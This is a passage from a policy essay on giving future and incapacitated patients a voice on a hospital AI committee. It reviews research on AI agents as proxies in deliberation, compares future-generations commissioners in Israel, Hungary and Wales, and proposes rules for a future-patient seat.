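Scheuermann and Aristidou warn that the two roles with decision rights raise hard questions of moral and legal responsibility. They recommend that stakeholders and experts help develop the system and decide which rights it gets, that its operators disclose where they use it and what data it was trained on, and that the human participants learn enough about AI to question it.

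The last two safeguards would work as well for future patients as for anyone else, but the first depends on people who can be present. A statistician can correct a bad forecast of how fast the rankings will decay, but has no special knowledge of how much risk patients in 2055 would accept to save staff time.

### Oversight and opposition

Whether an AI agent that speaks for future patients would help depends on why the committee is ignoring them. In *Algorithms in the room*, Mills and Sætra (2025) examine the claim that generative AI can bring neglected groups into decisions, and they divide those groups into two types.

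Some absent parties are "omitted, but not opposed". Decision-makers have limited attention and think first of what is familiar. When considering electric cars, an official in a rich country may picture cleaner city streets and forget the communities beside the mines. The official has nothing against those communities and might well consider them if someone brought them up. An AI system can help here by producing the missing view or by summarising more submissions than anyone has time to read.

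Other groups are "opposed, whether omitted or not". The decision-makers know what the group wants and reject it because it would cost too much, conflict with their aims or force an unpleasant choice. More information won't change their minds. It may make matters worse, because they can point to the AI's output as proof that they considered everyone. Mills and Sætra borrow the phrase "façade of inclusiveness" from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who used it to describe trade talks where poor countries had a seat but nobody listened to them. Mills and Sætra also cite a study in which police officers tended to follow an AI system's recommendations only when these matched what the officers already wanted to do.

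The managers who want to drop the yearly check may have overlooked later patients, or they may have considered them and wanted the staff hours anyway. In the first case, one clear forecast could be enough to change their minds. In the second, the forecast will be recorded in the minutes but won't stop the check from being dropped. The committee can look for evidence of which explanation is right by seeing whether the managers change the proposal after hearing an accurate account of the harm. If they leave it exactly as it was, they probably hadn't just overlooked later patients, although they may have weighed the harm honestly and found a more urgent use for the hours.

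Mills and Sætra see one way AI could help groups that face opposition. For example, an indigenous community that can't afford experts could use it to prepare its own case against an oil company. Future patients can't prepare their own case, but a patients' charity could use AI to prepare one for them without the hospital's permission.

They also point out that anyone who knows so little about a group that they need a simulation is badly placed to spot the simulation's errors. The only real check is to ask the group, which may make the simulation unnecessary. This is a strong argument wherever the group can answer. Future patients can't, so the committee has to rely on an intermediary that it can't check in this way.

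#### Two small trials

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a modest way for AI to speak for absent people, at a three-day student assembly on making a campus greener. Their tool transcribed the discussion, invented three people to represent stakeholders the assembly had overlooked, and wrote objections and questions for each. The 19 students used it for part of a one-hour session. Several of the invented people owned small businesses nearby, and some groups then added questions about the cost to such businesses to their list for an expert panel.

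Students said the tool raised points they had missed, but found some of its questions too general. One feared that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and suggested that it just list missing points without attributing them to an invented person. The trial shows that the tool widened the discussion, but not that it represented anyone, because nobody asked real shopkeepers whether it had described their concerns correctly.

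When EU Policy Lab (2026) used AI personas in conversations about the future, visitors had the opposite complaint, that the answers sometimes felt too specific and left less room for other views. Imaginary objects from the future, which couldn't respond, led to the richest discussions. A persona at the hospital, such as Maria, aged 34 in 2055, would have the same problem. She would make the risk vivid, but her opinions would be made up, and committee members might argue with her instead of looking at the data on rankings.

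### Agents that miss their chance to speak

An agent can't help anyone if it stays silent when the committee reaches the item that matters. Khan and colleagues measured how often this happens using recordings of 137 meetings in which four people, each with an assigned job, design a remote control. They used the first 60% of each meeting to profile one participant, then replayed the rest with an agent in that participant's place and checked whether it made the points the real person went on to make. There were 1,126 such points. All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4o.

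| | Agent that reads the transcript | Agent that also keeps a record of the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Made the participant's point in time | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| Spoke, but got no credit | 22.5% | 45.3% |
| Stayed silent | 51.4% | 2.5% |

In one meeting, the group asked whether there should be lights beneath the buttons. The absent designer's briefing covered this, but the ordinary agent said nothing. The agent with the meeting record suggested putting lights around or inside the buttons, which was almost exactly what the designer said next.

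The ordinary agent failed to recognise its opportunity even though it had the last 50 turns of the conversation. The better agent's main fault was choosing the wrong point. The 45.3% overstates its errors, because some of the answers that got no credit were late or incomplete, and others were sensible points from the briefing that the real person happened not to make.

Khan and colleagues also note that when the ordinary agent stays silent, it leaves no record of a decision. At the hospital, the minutes would show no objection from the agent for future patients, whether it had judged the proposal harmless or had failed to notice that the proposal concerned them. In the design with a meeting record, silence is a choice about a particular point, which developers can log. A hospital should insist on such a log, and could also require the agent to give a view on every proposal, so that it doesn't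 have to decide when to speak.

### What happens when agents deliberate together

A busy hospital might let agents speaking for staff, managers, present patients and future patients write a draft together before any human reads it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested what information survives such a discussion. They broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news topics into short facts, and had GPT-5 mark the ones that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial yes or no position, then talked with the others for three rounds. All the agents in a group normally ran on the same model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5).

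By the third round, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts had disappeared from what the agents were saying, depending on the model, the subject and who could hear whom. Some of this is ordinary shortening, since people don't repeat every fact in every round either. But talking to each other caused most of the loss when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news topics. They dropped 68% of the critical facts in a full discussion, compared with 19% when they went through three rounds without hearing one another.

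The agents also moved towards agreement. The majority's final position matched the answer the same model gave when asked alone in 59–76% of cases. A coin toss would match half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the agents were drawn towards the model's own answer, but far from completely.

Losing facts led groups of agents to the wrong verdict 19% of the time on simpler dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. Groups were also easy to mislead. When one agent argued from a false story, 59% of the final statements in full discussions contained the falsehood, although GPT-4.1 had recognised every such story as false when it could read the complete article.

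Telling agents to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but preserved hardly any facts. Mixing models from different companies helped more, with 60% of the critical facts still in use after three rounds, compared with 36% for a mixture of GPT versions. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were critical.

Suppose the agent for future patients begins by saying that rankings lose accuracy every year, and fastest for patients with rare conditions. Three rounds later, the agents might all agree that "accuracy should remain a priority" and no longer mention rare conditions. A human reader would see consensus and not know that anything was missing. Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems keep a shared list of the evidence, which a committee secretary could compare with the final draft.

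#### Good manners, little reasoning across perspectives

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, asks whether agents reason together the way citizens' assemblies are supposed to. The study used 1,980 runs, each with five agents, on 12 topics that real assemblies had discussed. The runs covered 11 set-ups using models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents deliberated in two-thirds of the runs, and in the rest they only answered the same survey twice.

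The main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Members rate a list of considerations, such as "cost matters more than speed", and rank the policy options. For each pair of members, researchers calculate how closely their ratings agree and how closely their rankings agree, both as correlations. Then

DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations).

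If two members' ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the index for that pair is 0. If their rankings correlate at 0.7 instead, the gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8. A high score means that people who share reasons tend to share conclusions, and people who disagree about one also tend to disagree about the other. A group can therefore score high without agreeing on policy.

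The agents were as polite and ready to justify themselves as people, scoring 2.94 on a four-point scale of discussion quality against 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. They did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on contested ones such as Swiss healthcare reform. Their initial opinions were about a third as varied as those of human members.

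Flechtner then gave agents personas drawn from real assembly members' answers. This made the groups more varied than human ones, but their DRI still didn't improve. Human members had mostly converged in their policy preferences, whereas the agents converged in their reasons and kept their preferences. The pilot had only 60 runs on three topics, so these results are tentative.

Flechtner concludes that current models can support human reasoning but shouldn't count as independent members of a deliberation, and applies this to tools that represent missing perspectives. The evidence seems stronger against a panel of only AI agents than against a single AI member on a human committee. In Fulay and Roy's assembly, the students did the reasoning, with the tool supplying points.

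### Simulated citizens

Another option is to simulate the future patients by giving a model hundreds of profiles and having it answer questions about the yearly check as each patient. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on living people, whose real answers were available for comparison. It compared the answers of 640 simulated Koreans to eight policy questions with national surveys. Six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, were off by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points.

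More detailed profiles didn't fix this. Giving GPT-6-sol a person's age, sex, education and region cut its error from 41 points to 30, but adding a whole life story left it at 31. The model did no better than chance at predicting which of two groups would favour a policy more. It also made its simulated people too alike. When asked for their first and second choices from a longer list, two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for real people.

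The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. Persuasion seems to explain little of this in five of the six models, where the groups ended up in nearly the same place even when each agent spoke for three rounds without seeing what the others said.

A harder test came from a panel of South Korean citizens that met in 2017 to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and after a simulated debate, most agents favored stopping construction under all six models. The simulated debate was much simpler than the real session, which had experts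 and moderators, but most of the models had already misestimated support before it began.

Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to bring out arguments, which doesn't require the simulated crowd to match a real one. They add that they had no benchmark for judging whether the arguments reflect what people think.

### Agents whose owners can check them

Living people can supply their own views and inspect the result. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built on this idea. An agent interviews its user and records what it learns in a memory file. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those for which it judges it has enough information, and writes an opinion for the user. It can also propose a group statement, and it ranks everyone's proposals. A voting rule combines the rankings to pick one winning statement.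 The user can edit any of this later, and a weekly email points out an action that may have misrepresented them.

Agents wrote more similar opinions within a discussion when they relied on memory alone than when they first interviewed their users on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, and longer memory files didn't make opinions more distinctive. The size of the difference between memory and interviews is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

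Users could correct the opinions their agents submitted, but of the 91 users whose agents had submitted one, only 8 had ever done so. Updating an agent's memory did not change the statements it had already made in other discussions.

Low and colleagues also found that statements the agents recognised as their own tended to be vague, while statements specific enough to act on lost support. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* compares the process to a popularity contest that rewards bland statements nobody objects to. For example, "The hospital values the safety of all its patients" would win wide support, but it would not require the hospital to keep the yearly check.

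#### Pluralistic agents for AI policy

In a larger study, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans how they felt about being represented in this way. Each participant helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities using three methods. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then speak for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

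Participants rated the three methods 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10. In the paper's headline result, being represented by an agent recovered 68% of the satisfaction that people lost when they dealt with a single AI instead of taking part themselves. It also recovered 82% of the lost perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire after each method. The reported effect sizes imply a recovery of about 58% when participants compared the methods side by side (0.33 ÷ 0.57), and 40% in their ratings during the process (0.08 ÷ 0.20). Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled".

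In a separate experiment, the researchers ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. If someone wanted a 40/30/20/10 split and the group settled on 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40 points, and the similarity is 100 minus half of that, or 80.

Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. They also had more influence when they spoke later in the round or ran on Claude Opus 5, while agents running on Mistral Large had the least. Telling agents to be more or less analytical made no significant difference. None of these factors reflects how much a person stands to lose. Whoever sets up the agent for future patients could therefore weaken it by telling it to be brief and cooperative, without changing the views it is given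 about those patients.

### Which results apply to people who cannot check

The satisfaction and fairness ratings don't apply to an agent for future patients, because they come from people who gave an interview and saw what their agent did with it. Approval from the hospital's staff and present patients may make such an agent easier to introduce, but it isn't approval from future patients.

Most of the failures carry over. An agent can omit a fact about rare conditions whether or not anyone with a rare condition could complain, and how much it says and when it speaks will affect its influence in the same way. Agents may sound even more alike when they speak for future patients, since Habermolt's agents drifted towards generic opinions even when they had a file on a real person.

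The size of the errors is harder to generalize, because Jang and colleagues measured errors of 23 to 31 points on eight Korean policy questions with two options each. A question about ranking systems might be easier or harder. But the models made these errors about living people whose opinions are widely reported in newspapers, so they are unlikely to do better on people who don't yet have any opinions.

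More than nine in ten Habermolt users never corrected their agents, so in practice the right to do so did little to distinguish most of them from people who can't. Researchers could still ask a sample of users whether their agents had represented them accurately. That option matters more than a right to correct that few people use, and it doesn't exist for future patients.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Read strictly, this would forbid simulating people not yet born. A ban would protect them from misrepresentation but could leave them with nobody to speak for them. The paper's demand for accountability is easier to meet. The hospital could name a person accountable for what the agent says, and let living people with similar interests, such as former intensive-care patients, help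 write the agent's instructions.

### Validating an agent for future patients

Researchers can test how well the agent notices harm, which is much of its job, even though no one can compare its statements with what patients in 2055 would have said.

Researchers could start with a simulated hospital, which they can run forward thirty years to see how each proposal would affect later patients. They could give the agent 20 harmful proposals and 20 harmless ones. An agent that objects to all 40 will catch every harmful proposal and still be useless, so the researchers need to count false alarms as well as missed harms. They should also hide some of the harms in long documents, since people who propose dropping a check in a real hospital would probably describe the change as "streamlining".

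Researchers could also test agents on past decisions whose effects on later patients are now known. They could give an agent a hospital's papers from 2006, ask what later patients would object to, and compare its answers with what happened to those patients and what they say now. However, the model's training data may include the results. All six of Jang and colleagues' models had learned how the reactor panel voted. That didn't help them imitate the panel, but such knowledge could easily make an agent look far-sighted in a historical test. Using a single hospital's unpublished decisions would reduce this risk. Even then, if patients are content today, that wouldn't prove that an objection in 2006 was wrong.

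The hospital can test the agent's near-term predictions by waiting. It could record what the agent predicts patients in 2028 will say about the ranking rule, keep the predictions sealed, and ask those patients when they arrive. Accurate predictions would justify some trust in the agent's predictions for 2030, but much less in those for 2055.

Researchers can also test what the agent's objections depend on. If they remove the data showing that rankings decay, the agent's objection to dropping the check should weaken. If they change only the order of speakers or the underlying model, the objection should stay the same. An objection that disappears when the model changes probably came from the model rather than the evidence. One that survives is more credible, but different models share much of their training data and can make the same mistake.

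It is also worth finding out whether the agent makes any difference. For a year, the hospital could show the committee the agent's comments on a random half of its proposals, and count how often members add a safeguard in each half. If the comments never change anything, the committee may be using the agent as the façade that Mills and Sætra describe. (Whether the agent would say the same thing in confidence as it says in front of the managers needs a different test.)

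An agent that did well on all these tests would have earned the consultant's right to speak, because it would have shown that it can find and explain harms to later patients, which is valuable on a committee that tends to forget. A vote is harder to justify. Voting on the yearly check also means deciding how much risk future patients should bear to save staff time today, and none of these tests can show that the agent knows what those patients would accept. The agent should therefore make claims the committee can check, such as "Rankings for rare conditions will be unreliable within four years, and here is the data," rather than claims it can't, such as "As a patient in 2055, I feel betrayed."

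## How the office of a proxy is designed

A human or AI proxy who sees harm coming also needs an office that gives them some means of preventing it. The office's designers must decide who appoints and removes the proxy, which subjects the office covers, what the proxy may see, who pays, and how long the term lasts. They must also decide whether the proxy may only advise, or may delay a decision, block it or challenge it in court.

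### Four real offices

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations' English overview of its work reproduces the law that set out its powers. Parliament had to send the commissioner every bill, invite him to committee debates on the bills he chose, and give him reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion. A summary of his opinion then went to the full parliament with the bill.

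The right to enough time was in effect a power to delay. Shlomo Shoham, the only person to hold the post, said that using it risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). He therefore used it rarely, and behind the scenes. Rose reports that he reviewed or initiated dozens of bills, on subjects including preventive healthcare and the coastline. When his term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him. Members complained about the commission's cost and interference in their work, and one objected that it had confused giving facts with deciding what was morally right.

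Hungary's first Ombudsman for Future Generations, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) reports that he had 34 staff and a right to take legal action. According to slides published by the OECD, he could also suspend official decisions that threatened irreversible damage. The slides describe the office as an environmental ombudsman, although the original plan had also covered social policy and private companies.

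In 2012 Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, and the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, published by the commissioner's office (AJBH), records that Fülöp, who held the post, resigned. His successors can reach the Constitutional Court only through the commissioner.

Rose calls this a downgrade by a right-wing supermajority. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, defend the merger because it lets the two officials act together. Their example is the town of Ózd, which shut public standpipes in 2013 because some poor families owed money. The commissioner and the deputy jointly argued that everyone has a right to a minimum of drinking water. But two independent ombudsmen could have written a joint report too. Szabó was also the deputy from 2012 to 2016.

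The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, in place since 2016, monitors and advises public bodies but can't block their decisions. Public bodies must follow the commissioner's formal recommendations or publish a good reason for doing something else. In the best-known case, the commissioner opposed a motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The First Minister's stated reasons were cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much the commissioner's opposition mattered.

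England's independent mental capacity advocates speak for one patient at a time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a health service body that proposes serious, non-urgent treatment for a patient without capacity must instruct an advocate if there is no relative or friend it can appropriately consult. The advocate can see the patient in private, read the records and seek a second medical opinion, and the hospital must take the advocate's report into account. The Act gives isolated patients a legal right to a spokesman, but they get one only if staff refer them. A House of Lords committee found in 2014 that many professionals knew too little about the Act.

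| | Israel's commissioner | Hungary's first ombudsman | Wales's commissioner | England's advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Speaker, from a shortlist | Parliament, by two-thirds | Welsh ministers | A provider paid by the local authority |
| Term | Five years, renewable | Six years | Seven years, once only | One case |
| Strongest power | Delaying a bill | Suspending decisions, going to court | Requiring public reasons | Challenging a decision, in court if necessary |
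| Outcome | Unfilled after 2006 | Reduced to a deputy in 2012 | Still running | Still running |

### Appointment, term and removal

Decision-makers who choose their own critic can pick someone unlikely to challenge them. To prevent this, Israel's law required a shortlisting committee of three members of parliament and three academics. A candidate needed four of the six votes, so the politicians could not shortlist anyone without an academic's support. But a parliamentary committee picked the academics, and the Speaker made the final choice.

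Hungary requires a two-thirds vote of parliament. This forces parties to compromise when none dominates, but gives no protection when one party holds two-thirds of the seats. Portfolio.hu's *Valódi függetlenséget ígér a Tisza-kormány a közjogi intézményeknek* (2026) similarly criticizes the new government's reforms to other public bodies. Experts or civic groups would have more say in nominations, but a two-thirds vote would often still decide, which could cause deadlock or new dependence on a party.

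Another option is to split the power to appoint between different parties. The Whanganui River in New Zealand, a legal person since 2017, has two guardians. Farzulla notes that the Crown appoints one and the local Māori people the other. Neither side can choose both guardians, but the two may disagree about what the river needs.

Deadlock is dangerous because it leaves the office vacant. Israel's law required a commissioner who left early to be replaced within 45 days, but at the end of a full term it required a timely appointment only "if at all possible". A substitute from the commissioner's staff was meant to cover any vacancy, yet the office still lapsed.

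A renewable term gives the proxy a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. A single long term avoids this, but the office loses an experienced proxy at the end and may have to keep a bad one until then. Removal involves a similar trade-off. Israel's Speaker could dismiss the commissioner, after a hearing and with a committee's agreement, for "an act inappropriate to his position". Such a vague ground might allow dismissal for an unwelcome opinion, but a very narrow list of grounds would protect a proxy who did the job badly.

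### Mandate, information and money

Israel's commissioner could take up almost any subject, including the economy, education, health and technology, but he had a staff of four and had to choose a few. A narrow mandate is easier to carry out, but harm outside it goes unexamined, and decision-makers can use its limits as an excuse to keep the proxy out of a discussion.

A proxy most needs access to information when the decision-maker holds all of it. Israel's commissioner could demand documents from any body subject to state audit. A minister could withhold material that endangered security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over whatever was safe to release. Providing this access takes staff time, and in a hospital it also threatens patients' privacy. The member for future patients would need outcome data but would seldom need to know anyone's name.

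Governments can also weaken a proxy through its budget, without changing its powers. In Malta, the members of the Guardian of Future Generations stepped down because their budget was so small, and the government then gave the office more money and staff. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had 60 staff but depended on government funding, and ministers closed it in 2011, citing cost as one reason. Israel's commissioner had a separate line in parliament's budget, but parliament still decided the amount. A guaranteed budget would protect the proxy better, but the government would have to keep paying for the office even if it achieved little.

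### From advice to veto

Advice leaves the decision with people whom others can hold responsible, but they can ignore it.

A duty to give reasons makes a proxy's advice harder to ignore. Belgium's government must explain why it rejects a recommendation from its council for sustainable development, whereas Luxembourg's similar council has no right to an explanation. Rose counts Belgium's rule as "hard power" because the government can't stay silent. Officials may still learn to give the same empty explanation every time, so the duty works best when they have to answer a specific claim, such as a forecast that rankings for rare conditions will fail within four years.

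Delay gives the proxy time to investigate and others time to notice the decision. It is especially useful when the harm would be irreversible. But if the hospital urgently needed to correct a fault in its ranking system, a two-month delay could kill patients. A proxy might also effectively veto a decision by delaying it repeatedly.

If a proxy has a right to sue, a judge makes the final decision, not the proxy. But courts are slow and expensive, and they can help only if the decision being challenged breaks a law. Dropping the yearly check, for example, might be unwise but legal.

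A veto offers the strongest protection against harmful decisions, but it can also block good ones. Suppose that a new ranking system would save ten more lives a year, and the committee member who represents future patients blocks it because she distrusts the supplier. Future patients can't dismiss her, and if the committee could dismiss her at will, it could also remove her for an honest objection. She would have power over present patients on behalf of people who never chose her. A veto also gives people more reason to try to control the seat.

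### Which offices survive

Of the 25 proxies for future generations in Rose's survey, 16 still existed when he wrote. Only four had any hard power. Eight of the ten councils made up of groups such as unions, employers and environmental charities had survived, compared with only four of the nine independent guardians, whose members are chosen mainly for their expertise. Rose suggests that having roots in several parts of society may keep the councils stable.

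He also gave each office a score out of 21, based on its formal powers, its access to the branches of government and stages of policymaking, and its legal basis. Hungary's first ombudsman and Israel's commissioner scored highest, with 19 and 15, and neither office still exists. Hungary's deputy (13) and Wales's commissioner (12) survive. France's council, which scored 6, lasted from 1993 to 1995. Its president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests.

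Rose concludes from such cases that guardians last longest when they have medium powers and a firm legal basis, and when they and politicians depend on each other to some extent. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only eight guardians. Malta's guardian has survived, although it has the same score as Britain's commission, which was abolished. Every closure happened around the time of a change of government, so party politics may explain as much as the design does. Hungary's ombudsman had a basis in the constitution, but a large enough majority could rewrite it.

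Some philosophers doubted that strong proxies could exist, because a short-sighted parliament would never create one. Israel and Hungary created them despite weak growth and high unemployment, but keeping them proved harder. A hospital's managers might likewise welcome a representative for future patients until she raised an objection that was expensive to address, so the rules should make her seat difficult to abolish during a dispute.

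Long survival isn't proof of good work either. An office that never gets in anyone's way gives nobody a reason to close it.

### Trustees, reserved seats and contestable claims

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Representing Future Generations* (2010) that democracies favour the present, a bias he called presentism. He proposed democratic trusteeship, in which today's citizens would protect the ability of later citizens to govern themselves. Shoham described his job in Israel similarly, saying he tried to keep the widest range of choices open.

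At the hospital, a trustee would argue for reversible decisions and the yearly check, because a committee can't decide to fix its rankings if it doesn't know they are failing. But trusteeship does more to protect later committees' control than to protect patients' lives.

Kristian Skagen Ekeli's *Giving a Voice to Posterity* (2005) considers a more direct idea, reserving some seats in a legislature for representatives of future people. These representatives would have votes but no veto. On a nine-member committee, one representative's vote would decide the result only when the other eight members split evenly, so the representative would usually have to persuade colleagues.

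Deciding who should fill the seats is difficult. If all voters choose, candidates have to appeal to the same present interests as everyone else. Andrew Dobson proposed an electorate drawn from the environmental movement, which would probably choose more committed representatives but would give some citizens more political influence than others. Neither electorate includes any of the people the winners would represent.

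Michael Saward's *The Representative Claim* (2010) focuses on what representatives do, whether or not anyone elected them. They claim to stand for a group and describe to an audience what the group needs. The audience may accept the claim, reject it or dispute the description. When the member says that "future patients need accurate rankings", she is describing a group's needs in this way, and her description may be wrong or incomplete.

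Saward's account explains how an unelected proxy can represent anyone, but it makes the choice of audience very important. If only the committee judges the proxy's claim, the managers can accept only the descriptions of future patients that suit them.

#### Who can answer for people who can't

Different people can contest parts of the claim on future patients' behalf, though nobody can contest all of it. A statistician can check how fast the rankings will decay. Former intensive-care patients can say whether the member understands what that care is like. People admitted two years later can say whether she was right about them. Relatives and friends of the unconscious stroke patient can challenge the sister's account.

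Outsiders can also set up a rival proxy. From 2000, the Hungarian campaign group Védegylet and its allies ran a "shadow" ombudsman under the rules of their own draft law, publishing reports on cases years before parliament created the real office. A patients' charity could do the same at the hospital if it could get the data. The charity would have its own interests, perhaps in the disease it raises money for, so if it disagreed with the official member, that would be a reason to examine the evidence but would not settle who was right.

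### Patients on AI committees

Stanford Health Care consults patients about AI more extensively than most hospitals do. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* describes a panel of 14 patients who receive basic training in AI and then meet in monthly focus groups. Staff explain each tool in simple terms and ask the patients what they value. Ethicists analyse the transcripts, combine them with the views of clinicians and developers, and send recommendations to the hospital's leaders.

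After a year, Michelle Mello, a law and health policy professor, reported that patients gave useful advice without slowing the assessments. Patients with long experience of the hospital could point out problems in the everyday work a tool would become part of. This is encouraging, but Mello helped develop the programme, and her account doesn't include how often the hospital changed or rejected a tool because of the panel.

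The panel's members give advice, and ethicists decide how to summarise it. The members can speak from experience about being ill, which makes them good critics of a proxy for later patients. But they are competent adults with time for monthly meetings, and their wishes may differ from those of patients who are unconscious or who will arrive in twenty years.

Stanford's approach is fairly typical in consulting patients without giving them a vote. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but didn't let them make the main design decisions. Researchers often wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money, and some used human or algorithmic stand-ins for the people affected.

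Many of those people could have answered for themselves, so a hospital should recruit real patients wherever it can.

Delgado and colleagues also stress the importance of what is "on the table". If the managers ask only whether to drop the yearly check now or next year, the member can't propose keeping it and cutting something else. Earlier critics called this kind of choice "pseudo-participation". A right to put proposals on the agenda would place little burden on the committee and may be more useful than a vote on options somebody else picked.

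### What the law requires

Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe how American and European law has recently moved towards involving the groups that AI affects. They find that many of the rules are soft or vague. Campaigners wanted communities to have real control, while regulators and companies wanted a way to manage risk, and consultation gave both sides something they wanted.

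The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for example, requires an organisation planning risky data processing to assess its impact. The organisation must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives, but only "where appropriate". Those people include an unconscious patient whose records feed the ranking system, but not a patient who will be born in 2045 and has no data yet. Under a 2024 draft of California's privacy rules, which was weaker still, a risk assessment "may involve external parties" such as consumer groups. Colorado, by contrast, required its task force on facial recognition to include representatives of affected people.

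The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use AI for most of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk. One of these is emergency patient triage, which would probably include a system that ranks patients for intensive care. Before first using the system, the hospital must describe:

- how and how often it will use the system
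- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what harm they might suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The hospital must also notify a regulator of the results and update the assessment when these facts change. Dropping the yearly check could well require an update, since it changes how humans oversee the system.

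This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest.

Article 27 doesn't require anyone to speak for the groups a hospital must list. The Act's preamble says only that organisations could involve representatives of affected people where appropriate. A hospital could list "patients over the next ten years", describe the risk accurately, and never appoint a proxy. The complaints procedure won't help patients who haven't arrived yet or can't complain.

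Incapacitated patients have more protection, mainly from ordinary medical law. The rules on surrogates entitle the stroke patient's sister to a say in the patient's treatment, and in England a patient with nobody to consult may get an advocate. But these rules don't provide a representative for unconscious patients as a group when a committee changes the system that ranks them.

Wales comes closest to giving future patients a legal voice. Its local health boards are among the public bodies that must consider long-term effects, and the commissioner can review how they do it. Even there, the law doesn't give future patients a representative on a hospital's AI committee. A hospital that wants one will usually have to create the seat itself.

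### A specification for the future-patient seat

The numbers below are suggestions that a hospital could adjust.

| Choice | Rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A patients' charity, a university and the regional health authority each name one member of a panel, which chooses from open applications. Hospital managers have no vote. | The panel may know little about the hospital. |
| Term and removal | One term of six years. Only the panel can remove the member, after a hearing, for misconduct or repeated absence. | A mediocre member may stay for years. |
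| Vacancy | The panel also names a deputy, who takes over at once. If both posts are empty, the committee can't weaken long-term safeguards except in an emergency. | A slow panel could hold up sensible changes. |
| Mandate | Any change to the ranking system that will last more than a year. Today's ranking of individual patients is excluded. | Some short trials will escape review. |
| Information | Proposals and test results three weeks before a vote, and outcome data without names. | More preparation for staff. |
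| Money | The regional authority pays for one day a week and an independent statistician. Cuts apply only to the next member. | Less money for care. |
| Powers | One vote, a right to propose changes, written reasons within two weeks if the committee rejects her advice, and one delay of up to 60 days per proposal. No veto. | The committee can still overrule her. |
| Challenge | She publishes her claims and evidence. Former patients, relatives and outside experts question her on them twice a year. | Public criticism may make her cautious. |

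The delay needs an emergency exception. If a senior doctor from outside the committee certifies that waiting would endanger patients, the change can go ahead for 60 days while the member examines it.

The human member should get a vote, but an AI agent shouldn't. Although neither can know what risks later patients would accept, the panel can question the member about her judgment and remove her for misconduct, and she can answer for her vote in public. She might still use an agent to search long proposals for hidden harm.

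Unconscious patients need a different proxy from later patients. They might gain from a change that harms that group, such as moving staff from the yearly check to the wards, and one person couldn't argue both sides. The hospital should appoint an independent advocate for any incapacitated patient who has no suitable relative, and let those advocates comment as a group on changes to the ranking rule.

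Under these rules, the managers would have to send the member their proposal three weeks before the vote on dropping the yearly check. She could use the 60-day delay to have the statistician estimate how quickly the rankings would decay, and propose a check every two years as a compromise. The committee might still vote to drop the check. It would then have to explain in writing either why it rejected the forecast or why it thought the hours saved were worth the harm, and anyone who later fell ill could read the explanation.

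## How a proxy comes to serve someone else

Even with these powers, the member for future patients might vote with the managers to drop the yearly check. She may have misread the forecast, or lack the training to follow it. She may have understood it and decided that the saved hours would do more good on the wards. Or she may hope that the managers will give her a job. She is captured only in the last case, although her vote is the same in all four.

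### What counts as capture

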